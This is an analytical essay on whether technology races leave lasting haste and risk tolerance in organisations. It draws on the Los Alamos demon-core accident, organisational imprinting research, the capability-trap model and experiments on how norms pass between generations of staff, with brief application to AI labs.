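# Do technology races leave lasting traits in the organisations that ran them?

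## What the question asks

A technology race is a contest in which organisations or states gain mainly by reaching a technical goal before their rivals. Examples include the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did and the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to land people on the Moon. Many politicians and executives now describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race. Organisations in a race have good reason to work fast and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It is much less clear whether they continue to do so once that reason is gone.

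Suppose a laboratory wins a race or drops out of one. Its deadline disappears, yet a year later it still ships products early and waives its own safety checks. The race may have changed the laboratory. It is also possible that the laboratory has a new deadline that an observer has not noticed, or that it was hasty from the start and outlasted more careful competitors for that reason.

Something close to this happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. According to The New York Review of Books, by late 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos had reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in August. Yet on 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was still bringing a plutonium core by hand to the edge of criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains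 itself. A beryllium shell, which reflects neutrons back into the core, slipped into place, and Slotin died nine days later. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) traces the method to the war, which had favoured expediency over safety, and adds that by the time Slotin died "such speed was no longer necessary". Hugh Paxton's short history in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, the Los Alamos course notes edited by Schlesser, also attributes the manual experiments to "wartime urgency". That cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiments went on for some nine months after the war.

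### Three explanations

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as quickly or with little caution, that remains after the incentive that produced it is gone. The claim that races leave lasting traits is a claim that they create dispositions. Two other possible explanations for the same behaviour are continuing pressure and selection. Under continuing pressure, the organisation acts as it did during the race because deadlines, budgets or competitors still push it to. Under selection, the race removed slow or cautious organisations without changing the ones that survived.

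| Explanation | What the race did | What to expect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | It changed the organisations that took part | Haste outlasts the pressure and fades slowly, if at all |
| Continuing pressure | It gave unchanged organisations a reason to hurry | Haste falls when pressure falls; where haste remains, a deadline, budget problem or rival remains too |
| Selection | It drove out slow or cautious organisations | The survivors stay hasty, and records from before the race show that they were hasty already |

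Distinguishing disposition from selection requires evidence from before the race, because the two look the same afterwards. To distinguish disposition from continuing pressure, we need a measure of the pressure, which is harder to get. Disposition, selection and continuing pressure can also all operate at once.

Los Alamos offers some support for each. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb programme, discussed the coming defeat of Germany with the Under Secretary of War on 27 March 1945. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes his note of the meeting, which records their agreement that the defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. This is a clear example of continuing pressure, because the work was to go on without the rival. A year later there was still a schedule of sorts. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality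 Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reproduces a report written a week after the accident by R. E. Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room with Slotin. Schreiber had gone there to check components for Operation Crossroads, the first nuclear tests after the war.

The fatal experiment was not part of that work. Graves, a colleague who planned to run experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes" once Schreiber had finished counting. Nobody needed the result that afternoon, so continuing pressure does little to explain why Slotin improvised, though it does explain why the laboratory was busy.

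Selection can also work inside an organisation, through who leaves. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* explains that he no longer had a purpose there once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project. If enough people like Rotblat leave, those who remain will be readier to press on, although no individual has changed. But Byers found that few workers at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, and names Rotblat as a notable exception. One departure cannot have altered the laboratory much, and Rotblat objected to the purpose of the bomb, not to careless handling of plutonium.

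Richard Feynman's recollection comes closer to describing a disposition. In a 1981 BBC interview, published in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he explained that he had joined the Manhattan Project because Germany might build the bomb, and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. Rotblat heard different reasons from colleagues who stayed: curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, hope of a quick end to the war with Japan, and fear for their careers. Those incentives were still in force, so they belong under continuing pressure. Both men were speaking decades later, and about whether to continue the work, not how carefully to do it.

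### How races end

A race ends most simply when someone wins. The National Academies' *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* describes contests in which a sponsor sets a technical goal and awards a prize to whoever meets it first. Charles Lindbergh won one in 1927 by flying nonstop between New York and Paris, for a $25,000 prize offered since 1919. Patent races have a similar structure. In the standard model, as Thompson and Kuhn describe it, firms invest over time to develop an idea, and the first to develop it gets the patent and all the profits. In some versions of the model, one firm's early lead ends the race almost as soon as it begins, which would leave the firms little time to learn anything.

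*Optimal Rules for Patent Races* observes that most patent races end before research and development is complete, so the winner may still have most of the work to do. This is useful for the present question because the same organisation continues the same project, and the only change is that the rival has gone. If the organisation keeps cutting corners, current pressure from the patent race cannot be the reason.

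States can also end a race by agreement. During the naval race of 1916–22 between the United States and Japan, President Wilson stressed that American building would stop as soon as the two sides agreed to limit arms, according to the encyclopedia entry *arms race*. Agreements often restrict a race without ending it. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to the number of ballistic missile launchers each then had. *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes the aims of such agreements as both cooperative and competitive, because each side wanted to slow the race while restraining the other more than itself.

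Races also end when a government or investor stops paying, or when a competitor can no longer keep up the effort. The other competitors may not find out immediately. Germany dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb well before the Americans knew it, and in the meantime they kept racing against it. An organisation responds to the competition it believes it faces, so the relevant dates are when its leaders learn that the race is over and perhaps when they later tell the staff.

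How a race ends affects what an observer can infer from an organisation's later conduct. A winner may keep its methods only because they have just succeeded. An organisation that loses its funding comes under new strain and has fewer people to check its work. A settlement may bring inspectors and reporting rules, which can make an organisation act more carefully even if its underlying tendencies have not changed.

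### If there is no finish line

The United States government's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", likens the contest with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the comparison in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that the space race had a clear endpoint in reaching the Moon, whereas AI capabilities keep accumulating with no fixed end. They add that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up competitors too. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

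Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads last. In stealth aircraft, and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. They also consider recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better AI systems and a small lead compounds. They answer that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will become the bottleneck. The case against a finish line is weakest here because it depends on a prediction about growth rates, and somebody could win the race if that prediction is wrong.

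If it is right, "after the race" has to mean a period in which competitive pressure is clearly lower than before, though not zero. A merger of rivals, an arms-control treaty or one of the current proposals to slow AI development could bring that about. The three explanations still make different predictions, but the differences are now a matter of degree. If continuing pressure is the only cause, haste should fall roughly in step with the pressure. If there is a disposition, haste should lag behind. The cleanest comparison is between two organisations that face the same competition today, one of which has been through a much harder race. No such comparison is possible yet for AI labs because the race is still on, so any statement about what they will be like afterwards is a forecast.

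### What counts as a disposition

The Los Alamos accident shows several things that can be mistaken for an organisation's disposition. One is the character of a single person. Slotin was bold, and The New Yorker recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned him he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. But seven other people were present, and Schreiber wrote that all but two of them knew enough about such assemblies to protest, and that nobody did. Graves was there to learn the technique for his own use. This looks like a shared way of working, but not conclusively, since Schreiber also wrote that everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgment. If they stayed silent out of deference to him, the silence might have ended when he left, whereas an organisation's disposition should survive a change of staff.

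Written policy is a poor guide as well. In August 1945 another physicist, Harry Daghlian, had dropped a tungsten-carbide brick while working alone with the same core, an accident that killed him. According to Malenfant, the laboratory responded with one new procedure, a ban on performing hazardous experiments alone, which Slotin obeyed. Schreiber reported that Slotin's experiment had nominally complied with the existing rules, and he doubted that a new set would prevent more accidents. Conduct had hardly changed between the two deaths, despite the new rule. Conversely, an organisation can keep a reckless-sounding slogan long after its engineers have become careful.

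People who spend years racing also get better at the work, and they stay better afterwards. A team that builds in a month what once took a year may not be cutting any corners, so lasting speed is weak evidence of a disposition to cut them until someone has checked what the team leaves out. In practice, skill and that disposition grow together. Schreiber recommended that anyone who stopped being nervous about critical assemblies should move to another job, which in effect treats long experience as a hazard.

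Judging haste also requires a standard of comparison. For Los Alamos, one such standard is safety practice at cyclotrons, the particle accelerators of the day. The laboratory's critical assemblies group did without the elaborate safety devices that were usual at cyclotrons, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014).

Speed and risk tolerance need separate treatment. Speed is how quickly an organisation gets from a decision to a result, and risk tolerance is how much chance of harm it accepts for a given gain. Writers on AI often treat them as one; Arbel and Tokson even call speed "incompatible with caution". At Los Alamos the two did not always go together. In July 1945, with the war still on, experimenters who dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a ring of uranium hydride stood behind a wall of concrete blocks and released the slug with a cord. Two of those experiments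 produced larger bursts of radiation than anyone intended, but the people involved received fairly small doses. Ten months later, with far less reason to hurry, Slotin stood over the core with his hand on the shell. Acceptance of risk fell only after his accident, and then abruptly, when the deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had built a remote-control facility. If this acceptance of risk was a disposition, a second death and a single order could largely override it.

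### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea to the study of organisations in his 1965 essay *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted 2000). He argued that organisations formed in the same period adopt the social technology of that period, meaning the ways of organising work then available, and tend to keep it, so old industries still resemble the period that produced them. He excluded arrangements that people make on the spur of the moment for a short-run purpose, such as a candidate's campaign committee, as opposed to a political party. A wartime crash programme has features of both. Los Alamos began with one urgent task, and we can ask what the race left behind there only because it later became a permanent laboratory.

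Later researchers called the process imprinting, a term from Konrad Lorenz's work in the 1930s on goslings, which follow the first creature they meet after hatching. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the definition now in general use, which Marquis restates in *Theorizing Historical Processes*. Under this definition, an organisation has a sensitive period, a limited time in which it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it takes on prominent features of its environment, which then "continue to persist despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods". One study Marquis cites found that Lithuanian firms founded under socialism had trouble adapting to the market economy that followed. Another traces features of the present-day Paris Opera to its founding under Louis XIV.

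Marquis describes imprints as stable but liable to decline. He contrasts them with path dependence, in which later events keep reinforcing an early and partly accidental choice, as with the layout of the typewriter keyboard. After a race, an imprint should therefore hold steady or weaken, whereas a path-dependent habit could become harder to change each year.

Taken strictly, the definition also limits which organisations a race could imprint. The typical sensitive periods are founding and major transitions, such as a stock market listing or a change of main business. A laboratory created for the race therefore qualifies, but a company already decades old when it joined would qualify only if the race also disrupted its structure or line of work.

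## How a race can form traits in an organisation

### Starting up during a race

An organisation founded during a race has no earlier habits to give up. Its founders hire people for the immediate task, decide which departments get the money and show by example what counts as good work. Those choices can outlast the race, because undoing them means moving staff and budgets and taking status away from some people.

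The standard illustration is the American semiconductor industry. *Lasting History* (Wang and Xie, 2016), a Chinese review of imprinting research, takes it from a 1988 chapter by the management scholar Warren Boeker. Between 1950 and 1960 the defence sector was the largest buyer of American semiconductors, and it paid high prices to encourage firms to experiment. Most firms founded in those years put a lot of weight on innovation. After 1960 private customers became the main buyers and firms competed on price. Firms founded then put much less weight on research and concentrated on efficient production and strict cost control. The shift to private buyers was gradual, and in 1962 the government still bought every integrated circuit produced.

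The race brought in a rich customer with particular tastes. In *Strategic Change* (1989), Boeker explains how such conditions at a firm's founding shape its first strategy by helping to build agreement inside the firm around one approach. Once the senior people all believe in research, a manager who wants cheaper chips has to argue with colleagues who got their jobs because they were good at research. Boeker also found that later conditions affect how far the first strategy continues.

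The comparison between older and younger firms is close to the one needed to answer this question. In 1970, for example, both groups could sell to the same private customers, so if the older firms still put more into research, the market of 1970 does not explain the difference. But some of the older firms may have kept their defence contracts, which would be continuing pressure, and firms that were poor at innovation may have closed in the 1950s, which would be selection. A lasting taste for research also differs from a lasting tendency to hurry or to accept danger, and a buyer who pays generously for experiments creates in some ways the opposite of deadline pressure.

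*The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences* compares four early entrants to the semiconductor industry: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They differed markedly in their technological goals and in how well they joined research to manufacturing. The case studies relate these differences to each firm's origins and its circumstances on entry, which had lasting effects because the firms were limited in how far they could change. We should therefore not expect a race to form the same traits in every organisation that takes part.

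### What founders leave behind

Some of the variation comes from the founders' own ideas, which are hard to recover years later. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tried to record them early. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes how the project began. The researchers identified 676 technology firms in Silicon Valley that had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old. They approached 250 of these firms, and 100 agreed to take part. Later rounds brought the total to 173.

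The researchers asked each founder whether they had started with an organisational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. About two-thirds of the founders in the first round could describe one. Others rejected the idea, including one who called models "a source of failure for start-ups". The researchers then sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. There were 36 possible combinations, but the answers clustered in a few, and Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, settled on five models.

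| Founder's model | What keeps people there | How the firm chooses them | How it controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for a specific task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | Fit with the firm's values | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a specific role | Formal procedures |
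| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for a specific task | Direct supervision |

Haste is most likely to enter a founder's blueprint for an organisation through hiring. Founders who hired for specific skills wanted people who could be useful as quickly and cheaply as possible, while those who hired for potential were thinking of projects that did not exist yet. A race favours hiring for specific skills. The engineering model was the most common among founders, partly because the researchers used it as the default when an answer was unclear.

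Baron and colleagues (1999) found in *Building the iron cage* that firms started by founders with a bureaucratic model later had more management and administration than otherwise similar firms. The difference was largest when compared with firms founded on the commitment model. Early staffing also mattered, as firms with a higher proportion of women in their first year became less bureaucratic.

The current chief executive's model was unrelated to the present amount of administration. This is a good reason to doubt that founders had rewritten their memories to fit the company they now saw. If they had, the chief executive's model, which described the present, should have predicted administration at least as well as the founder's. Baron and colleagues still call their findings suggestive and not definitive.

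In the same data, 64.3% of firms with a founder still as chief executive had kept the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23.6% of firms run by someone else. Most successors therefore had different ideas about how to employ people, yet the size of the administration tracked the founder's ideas rather than theirs. This is probably because the founder's ideas had become posts and procedures, which remained when the chief executive changed. If this holds for races too, replacing the director who ran one would change the organisation less than people expect.

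Researchers disagree about how much an organisation changes after its founders leave. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that its strategy often changes, partly because successors tend to come from outside. Minjae Kim, quoted in Rice Business' *founder turnover can leave startups stranded*, holds that losing a founder often locks a start-up into its old ways. Both can be right, because a new chief executive can announce a new strategy quickly, but working habits take longer to change.

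### Why founding traits last, and where they give way

In Wang and Xie's summary, Stinchcombe gives three reasons why an organisation may keep its old ways: they may still be the most effective, they may be protected by tradition, ideology and people with something to lose, or the organisation may face too little competition to have to change. The third reason could apply after a race. During the race, any habit that slows an organisation down puts it at a disadvantage. Once the race ends, no competitors are left to penalise the habits it produced, so the organisation can keep rushing long after rushing has stopped being useful.

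An organisation is most likely to lose a founding trait when money runs out. Michael Hannan, a co-founder of the Stanford project, told Stanford GSB (2007) that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs. Some founders and chief executives said they had moved to tighter controls because investors pressed them to, particularly when money was short. If a race ends with the loss of its funding, the organisation might therefore lose the traits it formed during the race, though the cuts could easily create new bad habits.

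Changing the founder's model is also dangerous. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that it destabilises a young firm more than replacing a founder-chief executive with an outsider does. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a summary of this work by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that firms that changed the model were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it. Some of that gap must be due to the cash crises, since a firm that changes its model because it is nearly broke was already likely to fail.

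Whatever their cause, the failures bias later observations. If firms that change tend to close, the survivors will mostly be firms that never changed. This selection effect makes founding traits look more durable than they are, which favours the imprinting theory. Wang and Xie report a related finding by Swaminathan (1996) that organisations founded in hard conditions died at a higher rate at first than those with an easier start, but at a lower rate later. Hardship may have taught the survivors something, but it is just as possible that the weak organisations had already closed.

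AcaWiki's *Organizational growth* summarises a study by Eisenhardt and Schoonhoven of semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985, with sales figures for 92 of them. The founding team influenced growth more than later chief executives did. The effects of the team and of the founding environment also increased with time, which surprised the researchers. This pattern looks more like path dependence than an imprint, but growth compounds, so a firm that starts well can pull further ahead each year without having any lasting trait.

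This research gives fairly strong support to the general claim that choices made at founding can shape an organisation after the founders' reasons for them no longer apply. But none of it measured haste or tolerance of danger, or tracked an organisation after a race, so the claim that haste persists in this way is an extrapolation.

### Joining a race late

Many competitors are older than the race they join, and a race can imprint them only by opening a new sensitive period. This can happen when a company has to change its main business, because it must then rebuild its departments, appoint new senior staff and write new procedures, all in a hurry. If a company only tells its existing staff to work faster, no such period opens, and on this theory it should slow down again when the order lapses.

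Sprague Electric and Motorola were both established manufacturers before they made semiconductors. The case studies connect their later conduct both to their origins and to the conditions they met on entering the new industry. We would expect the conditions at entry to have a lasting effect if entry was a second sensitive period. The connection to their origins means that they also kept some traits from before they entered.

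*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (2020) uses the term "sedimented imprints" for imprints that develop over time. A later imprint covers an earlier one without removing it, as new sediment covers old. If races leave imprints this way, a company that existed before the race could recover some of its earlier ways of working when the race ends, because people who remember them may still work there and the old procedures may still be on file. A laboratory created for the race has no earlier ways to recover. If both slowed down at the same rate after the race, that would suggest the company's earlier imprints had little effect.

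Ordinary adaptation is easily mistaken for a late imprint. Almost any company speeds up when a competitor threatens it, which shows only that its managers respond to competition. Wang and Xie point to a study by Zhang and colleagues that uses China's 1992 economic reform as a dividing line and asks whether firms remain shaped by the conditions of their founding or keep adjusting. If the older firms came to behave just like the new ones, that would show that they could adapt, but not whether the reform had imprinted them. To show an imprint, conditions would have to change again and the older firms would have to keep behaving as they had since the reform. In a race, that second change is the end of the race.

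Success may help a late change last. Wang and Xie say that managers credit good results to their own ability and so repeat whatever they did before. Bad results do not reliably change this, because managers who dislike uncertainty avoid trying something new. An established company that wins a race after cutting its testing in half will probably conclude that half the testing was unnecessary, though it cannot tell from a single win whether that is true.

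Wang and Xie combine this with other published findings into a diagram of eight feedback loops, six of which strengthen an imprint and two of which weaken it. In one of the weakening loops, an organisation becomes more expensive and less reliable as it invests more in equipment and skills that suit only its old ways. The findings come from separate studies, and nobody has tested the loops as a single system. The diagram is also hard to reconcile with the distinction Wang and Xie make between imprinting and path dependence, since a trait held in place by six reinforcing loops would be hard to tell from a path-dependent one.

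### Haste that creates the next deadline

Haste can also sustain itself without any sensitive period, by creating conditions some months later that call for more haste.

Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning described one version in *The Speed Trap* (2002), a close study of a single internet start-up. They argued that the firm's early emphasis on fast decisions created a need for further fast decisions. For example, a firm might decide in an afternoon to promise a product by June. It then has to hire at once, the new staff need work, and their salaries bring forward the date by which the firm must raise more money. Each decision is quick because the one before it left so little time. Much of the pressure here comes from the firm's own commitments, rather than from rivals' improvements as in Red Queen competition. But a start-up has investors and competitors throughout its life,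 so we cannot tell from one such case whether the cycle would have continued without them.

The capability trap is a more exact version of the idea. Repenning and John Sterman developed it in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), from one company's attempts to improve two of its core processes. Capability here means how much an organisation gets out of an hour of work, and it depends on such things as the state of the equipment, the training of the staff and the quality of the test procedures. It is a stock, like water in a leaking tank: time spent on upkeep fills it, and wear, forgetting and obsolescence drain it. In its simplest form:

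next month's capability = C + gM − dC

this month's output = C × (T − M)

C is current capability, T is the total hours available, and M is the hours spent on maintenance and improvement. g is the gain from each of those hours, and d is the fraction of capability lost each month. The trap arises because M appears in both lines. Taking an hour from maintenance raises output this month but reduces C only from next month on.

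Suppose a workshop has 100 hours a month to divide between production and maintenance. Its capability, the number of units it makes per hour of production, starts at 1. Capability falls by 10% a month and rises by 0.005 for each hour of maintenance. With 20 hours of maintenance, the gain and loss are both 0.1, so capability holds steady and the workshop makes 80 units a month. Then a rival appears, and the manager moves all 100 hours to production. The figures below show monthly output, rounded.

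| Month | Maintain throughout | Skip maintenance | Skip, then resume in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| 4 | 80 | 73 | 73 |
| 5 | 80 | 66 | 52 |
| 6 | 80 | 59 | 55 |
| 7 | 80 | 53 | 58 |
| 8 | 80 | 48 | 60 |

Neglecting maintenance is a reasonable choice for the manager if the race is short enough. Output rises by a quarter in the first month, and over the first five months the workshop makes about 410 units, compared with 400 under proper maintenance. By month 4, however, monthly output has fallen below the old level, even with everybody working as hard as they can.

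Suppose the rival gives up at the end of that month. Customers still expect 80 units. The workshop will make 66 in month 5 if the manager keeps all hours on production, or 52 if maintenance resumes. Both miss the target, and a manager whose superiors look at monthly figures will choose 66. The 14-unit shortfall then becomes the next emergency and a reason to skip maintenance again. The loop can now continue without the rival, as long as a customer or sponsor still expects what the workshop used to deliver.

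Compared with continued neglect, resuming maintenance after a four-month race lowers output in months 5 and 6 and raises it from month 7, but the accumulated loss is not made up until month 9. Monthly output takes until month 24 to return to within 5% of its old level, so recovery lasts well over a year. During that time, someone has to protect the workshop by accepting lower output or paying for extra hours.

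The capability trap does not fit neatly into the three explanations. The workshop hurries because it has a real shortfall, so strictly this is continuing pressure and not a disposition. But the race produced the shortfall, so it still had a lasting effect. An observer can tell a trap from a disposition by how the workshop behaves once it has cleared the backlog and has time to spare. A trapped workshop will start maintaining its machines again, while one with a disposition to hurry will keep skipping maintenance.

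Repenning and Sterman also explain how being trapped could create a disposition. When output falls because a process is run-down, managers tend to blame the staff for not working hard enough. The managers apply pressure, the staff quietly drop maintenance to meet the target, and output rises at once, which seems to prove the managers right. After several rounds, the managers believe that their staff perform only under pressure, and they could carry that belief into a period when nothing is urgent.

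The model assumes that the skipped work was worth doing, but some of what organisations drop in a race is waste, and dropping it saves time without reducing capability. Races can also bring in money, which can let an organisation hire enough people to produce more and maintain its equipment at the same time. Finally, the model cannot explain an organisation that stays hasty and productive for a decade, because the trap should make output fall.

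Safety work fits the model least well, which is not reassuring. A workshop that stops oiling its machines produces less within months, and the poor figures eventually give someone a reason to intervene. If it stops inspecting its pressure vessels, it may lose no output for years. Each year without an accident makes the inspections look less necessary, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins, and their absence may go unnoticed until a vessel bursts.

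## How traits pass to new staff, and how they fade

Most people who work through a race eventually leave. If the organisation still hurries after they leave, newcomers must have learned the habit from someone or something that stayed. How long a trait lasts therefore depends on who or what passes it on and how quickly staff change.

### Where an organisation keeps a trait

The traits a race leaves behind persist most obviously in people. An engineer who spent five years approving designs after a single test may keep doing so out of habit, and she takes the habit with her when she leaves. Routines last longer than personal habits because newcomers learn them as the way to do the job. Someone who joins after the race may learn a two-day test without ever hearing that it once took two weeks.

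Tools can preserve a trait even when nobody remembers the reason for it. If programmers build a release system during a race that lets one person approve a change, it will still accept a single approval ten years later. Promotion passes traits on more slowly. A race favours people who deliver early, and some of them later sit on the committees that choose the next managers. They are likely to prefer candidates like themselves. Newcomers also learn what their colleagues admire from stories, such as one about a small team that saved a launch over a weekend, but only if people keep telling those stories.

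Zucker (1987) identifies two features of institutionalised behaviour: people experience it as something like a rule, and it is part of formal structures that do not depend on particular individuals. If so, tools, written procedures and promotion criteria should survive staff departures best. This fits the Stanford finding that administration followed the founder's ideas even under a successor. But these are also the easiest things to change deliberately. A director can introduce a second approval in an afternoon, but cannot make engineers uneasy about skipping a test just by ordering it, if they have skipped that test for years.

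*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, by MacNeil and Sherif, gives one example of a custom that faded and one of a custom that lasted. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught this to the first conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. Large numbers of civilians had joined, and nothing in civilian life resembled the custom. English spelling still follows awkward conventions that Norman-French scribes introduced centuries ago. Dictionaries record the rules, and when a single writer departs from them, readers see a spelling mistake.

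Stating a habit as a rule may help it survive. In one experiment in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants learned that "Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries", with no reason given, and the information then passed down a chain of four generations. The share of responses that were bare instructions fell from 91% to 63%, yet the last generation still regarded the berries as forbidden. Much of what a race teaches is never stated as a rule. Few organisations write down that staff should skip a check, so stating habits as rules may help caution survive more than haste.

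### Hiring, socialisation and turnover

Harrison and Carroll built a formal model of this process in *Keeping the Faith* (1991) and later expanded it into a book. Each simulated member has a score for how fully he or she shares the organisation's culture. Hiring sets a newcomer's first score, socialisation (taking on the organisation's ways) changes it, and people with low scores are more likely to leave. In the simulations the average score usually stabilised, even in organisations that grew fast or lost many people each year.

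Rapid growth brings in many people who do not share the culture, but newcomers are also the easiest to influence, and those who never adapt tend to leave. The effect of turnover therefore depends on who leaves. An organisation that loses veterans has fewer people to teach its culture, whereas the departure of people who do not fit raises the average fit among staff, even if no one who stays has changed.

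A later version of the model, in Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, let every member influence every other, and the strength of each tie varied with how similar the two people were. Influence among cohorts, groups of people who join at about the same time, helped keep the culture stable as turnover rose. A race could produce strong cohorts because it brings in many people at once and puts them through the same experience.

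A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In *Shape up or ship out*, Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) ran further experiments on a model of this type to test how far the published conclusions held when the assumptions changed. There is also some evidence from a real firm that the basic processes exist. *Enculturation Trajectories* used 10.24 million internal emails from a midsized technology firm to track how well each employee's language fitted the firm's culture. It reports that people who adapted quickly after joining were less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, and that employees who had once fitted in and then drifted away were more likely to resign. Adopting a firm's language is different from adopting its tolerance of danger, but an organisation that loses people who don't fit its culture could hold on to a racing culture for a long time.

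### A simple calculation

The following illustration is much cruder than Harrison and Carroll's model, but it gives a feel for the time involved. Let G be the gap between an organisation's average level of a trait and the outside norm. Each year a share q of the staff is new. Newcomers arrive at the outside norm and take on a fraction s of the organisation's trait, while everyone else stays the same. Then:

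next year's gap = (1 − q)G + qsG = G × [1 − q(1 − s)]

The half-life of the trait is the time in which this gap shrinks by half:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ −ln[1 − q(1 − s)]

If a fifth of the staff are new each year and newcomers take on half of the trait, the gap shrinks by 10% a year. If a firm doubles in a year without losing anyone, half its staff are new (q = 0.5).

| Share of staff new each year (q) | Fraction newcomers take on (s) | Half-life | Gap left after 10 years |
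|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 6.6 years | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 34 years | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 years | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 13.5 years | 60% |

How long a trait lasts depends more on how well an organisation trains newcomers than on its staff turnover. An organisation that doubles in size every year but trains its newcomers thoroughly keeps a trait about twice as long as one that replaces a fifth of its staff and trains the replacements half as well. Fast hiring, as at today's AI labs, would therefore dilute an early culture quickly only if the newcomers learned little of it.

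The calculation leaves out most of what could slow the decay. If managers hire people who are already hasty, or recruit from a rival that ran the same race, the newcomers do not start at the outside norm. If careful people leave first, the gap may never close. A habit built into a tool lasts until someone replaces the tool, regardless of staff turnover. The trait could also fade faster than calculated, because people who stay can change their minds and might do so quickly once the pressure lifts. The formula describes the period after the race. During the race, newcomers feel the same pressure as everyone else and don't need to learn haste from colleagues.

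### Planting a habit in the laboratory

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested whether a group would keep a habit after the people who introduced it had left. They used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because the light does not move, people asked to estimate the distance rely heavily on what others say. Left to themselves, participants estimated about 4 inches on average.

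Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators who posed as ordinary participants and gave estimates of 15 to 16 inches. After each round of judgements, which counted as a generation, a new participant replaced one member of the group. The collaborators left first. The experimenters compared four arrangements, with groups of two to four people and one to three collaborators, against two control conditions without collaborators. In the strongest condition, a group of four began with three collaborators, so the fourth generation was the first without any.

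The habit of exaggerating outlived the people who had introduced it, continuing for several generations after the last plant had left. But in every condition the estimates fell sharply towards the natural level. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that the strongest conditions might produce a tradition that lasted undiminished, but they found that the number of plants made little clear difference. They attributed the decay to each newcomer guessing slightly lower than his or her elders, which gave the next newcomer lower guesses to learn from.

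MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm was too extreme and too narrow to last. They repeated the design with high school boys in groups of four. The plants' estimates spanned 7 inches, the usual range for such judgements, and centred on 12 inches in one condition and 18 in the other. Groups that never had a plant averaged between about 4 and 6 inches throughout.

| Generation without plants | 12-inch norm: average estimate | 12-inch norm: estimates still in the planted range | 18-inch norm: average estimate | 18-inch norm: estimates still in the planted range |
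|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 in | 83% | 13.1 in | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 in | 37% | 7.0 in | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

By the fourth of these generations, nobody in the room had ever sat with a plant, yet 72% of estimates in the 12-inch groups were still in the range the plants had used. This is direct evidence that a norm can pass between people who never met its source. But there were only two groups in each condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

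The gap between the estimates of groups that had plants and the average of groups that didn't halved about every five generations in the 12-inch condition and in under three in the 18-inch condition. With a quarter of the group new each time, the formula above matches the slower decay if s is about 0.5. It matches the faster decay only if s is below 0.1, which would mean that newcomers learned almost nothing from the group. But more than half of the first newcomer's estimates fell in the planted range, so the people already in the room must also have lowered their own estimates, which the formula does not allow for.

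MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that current conditions differ from those in which it formed, so a race's habits become more arbitrary when the race ends. Their results suggest that the most extreme habits would then disappear fast, while a moderate loosening of standards could outlast several turnovers of staff. But in the experiment, each newcomer's own impression of the light pulled their estimates back towards 4 inches. Staff who skip an inspection get no such signal until something breaks, so a lax standard may fade more slowly than either norm did in the experiment. MacNeil and Sherif also caution that their task mattered little to the participants, and that people hold on to political or religious attitudes for much longer.

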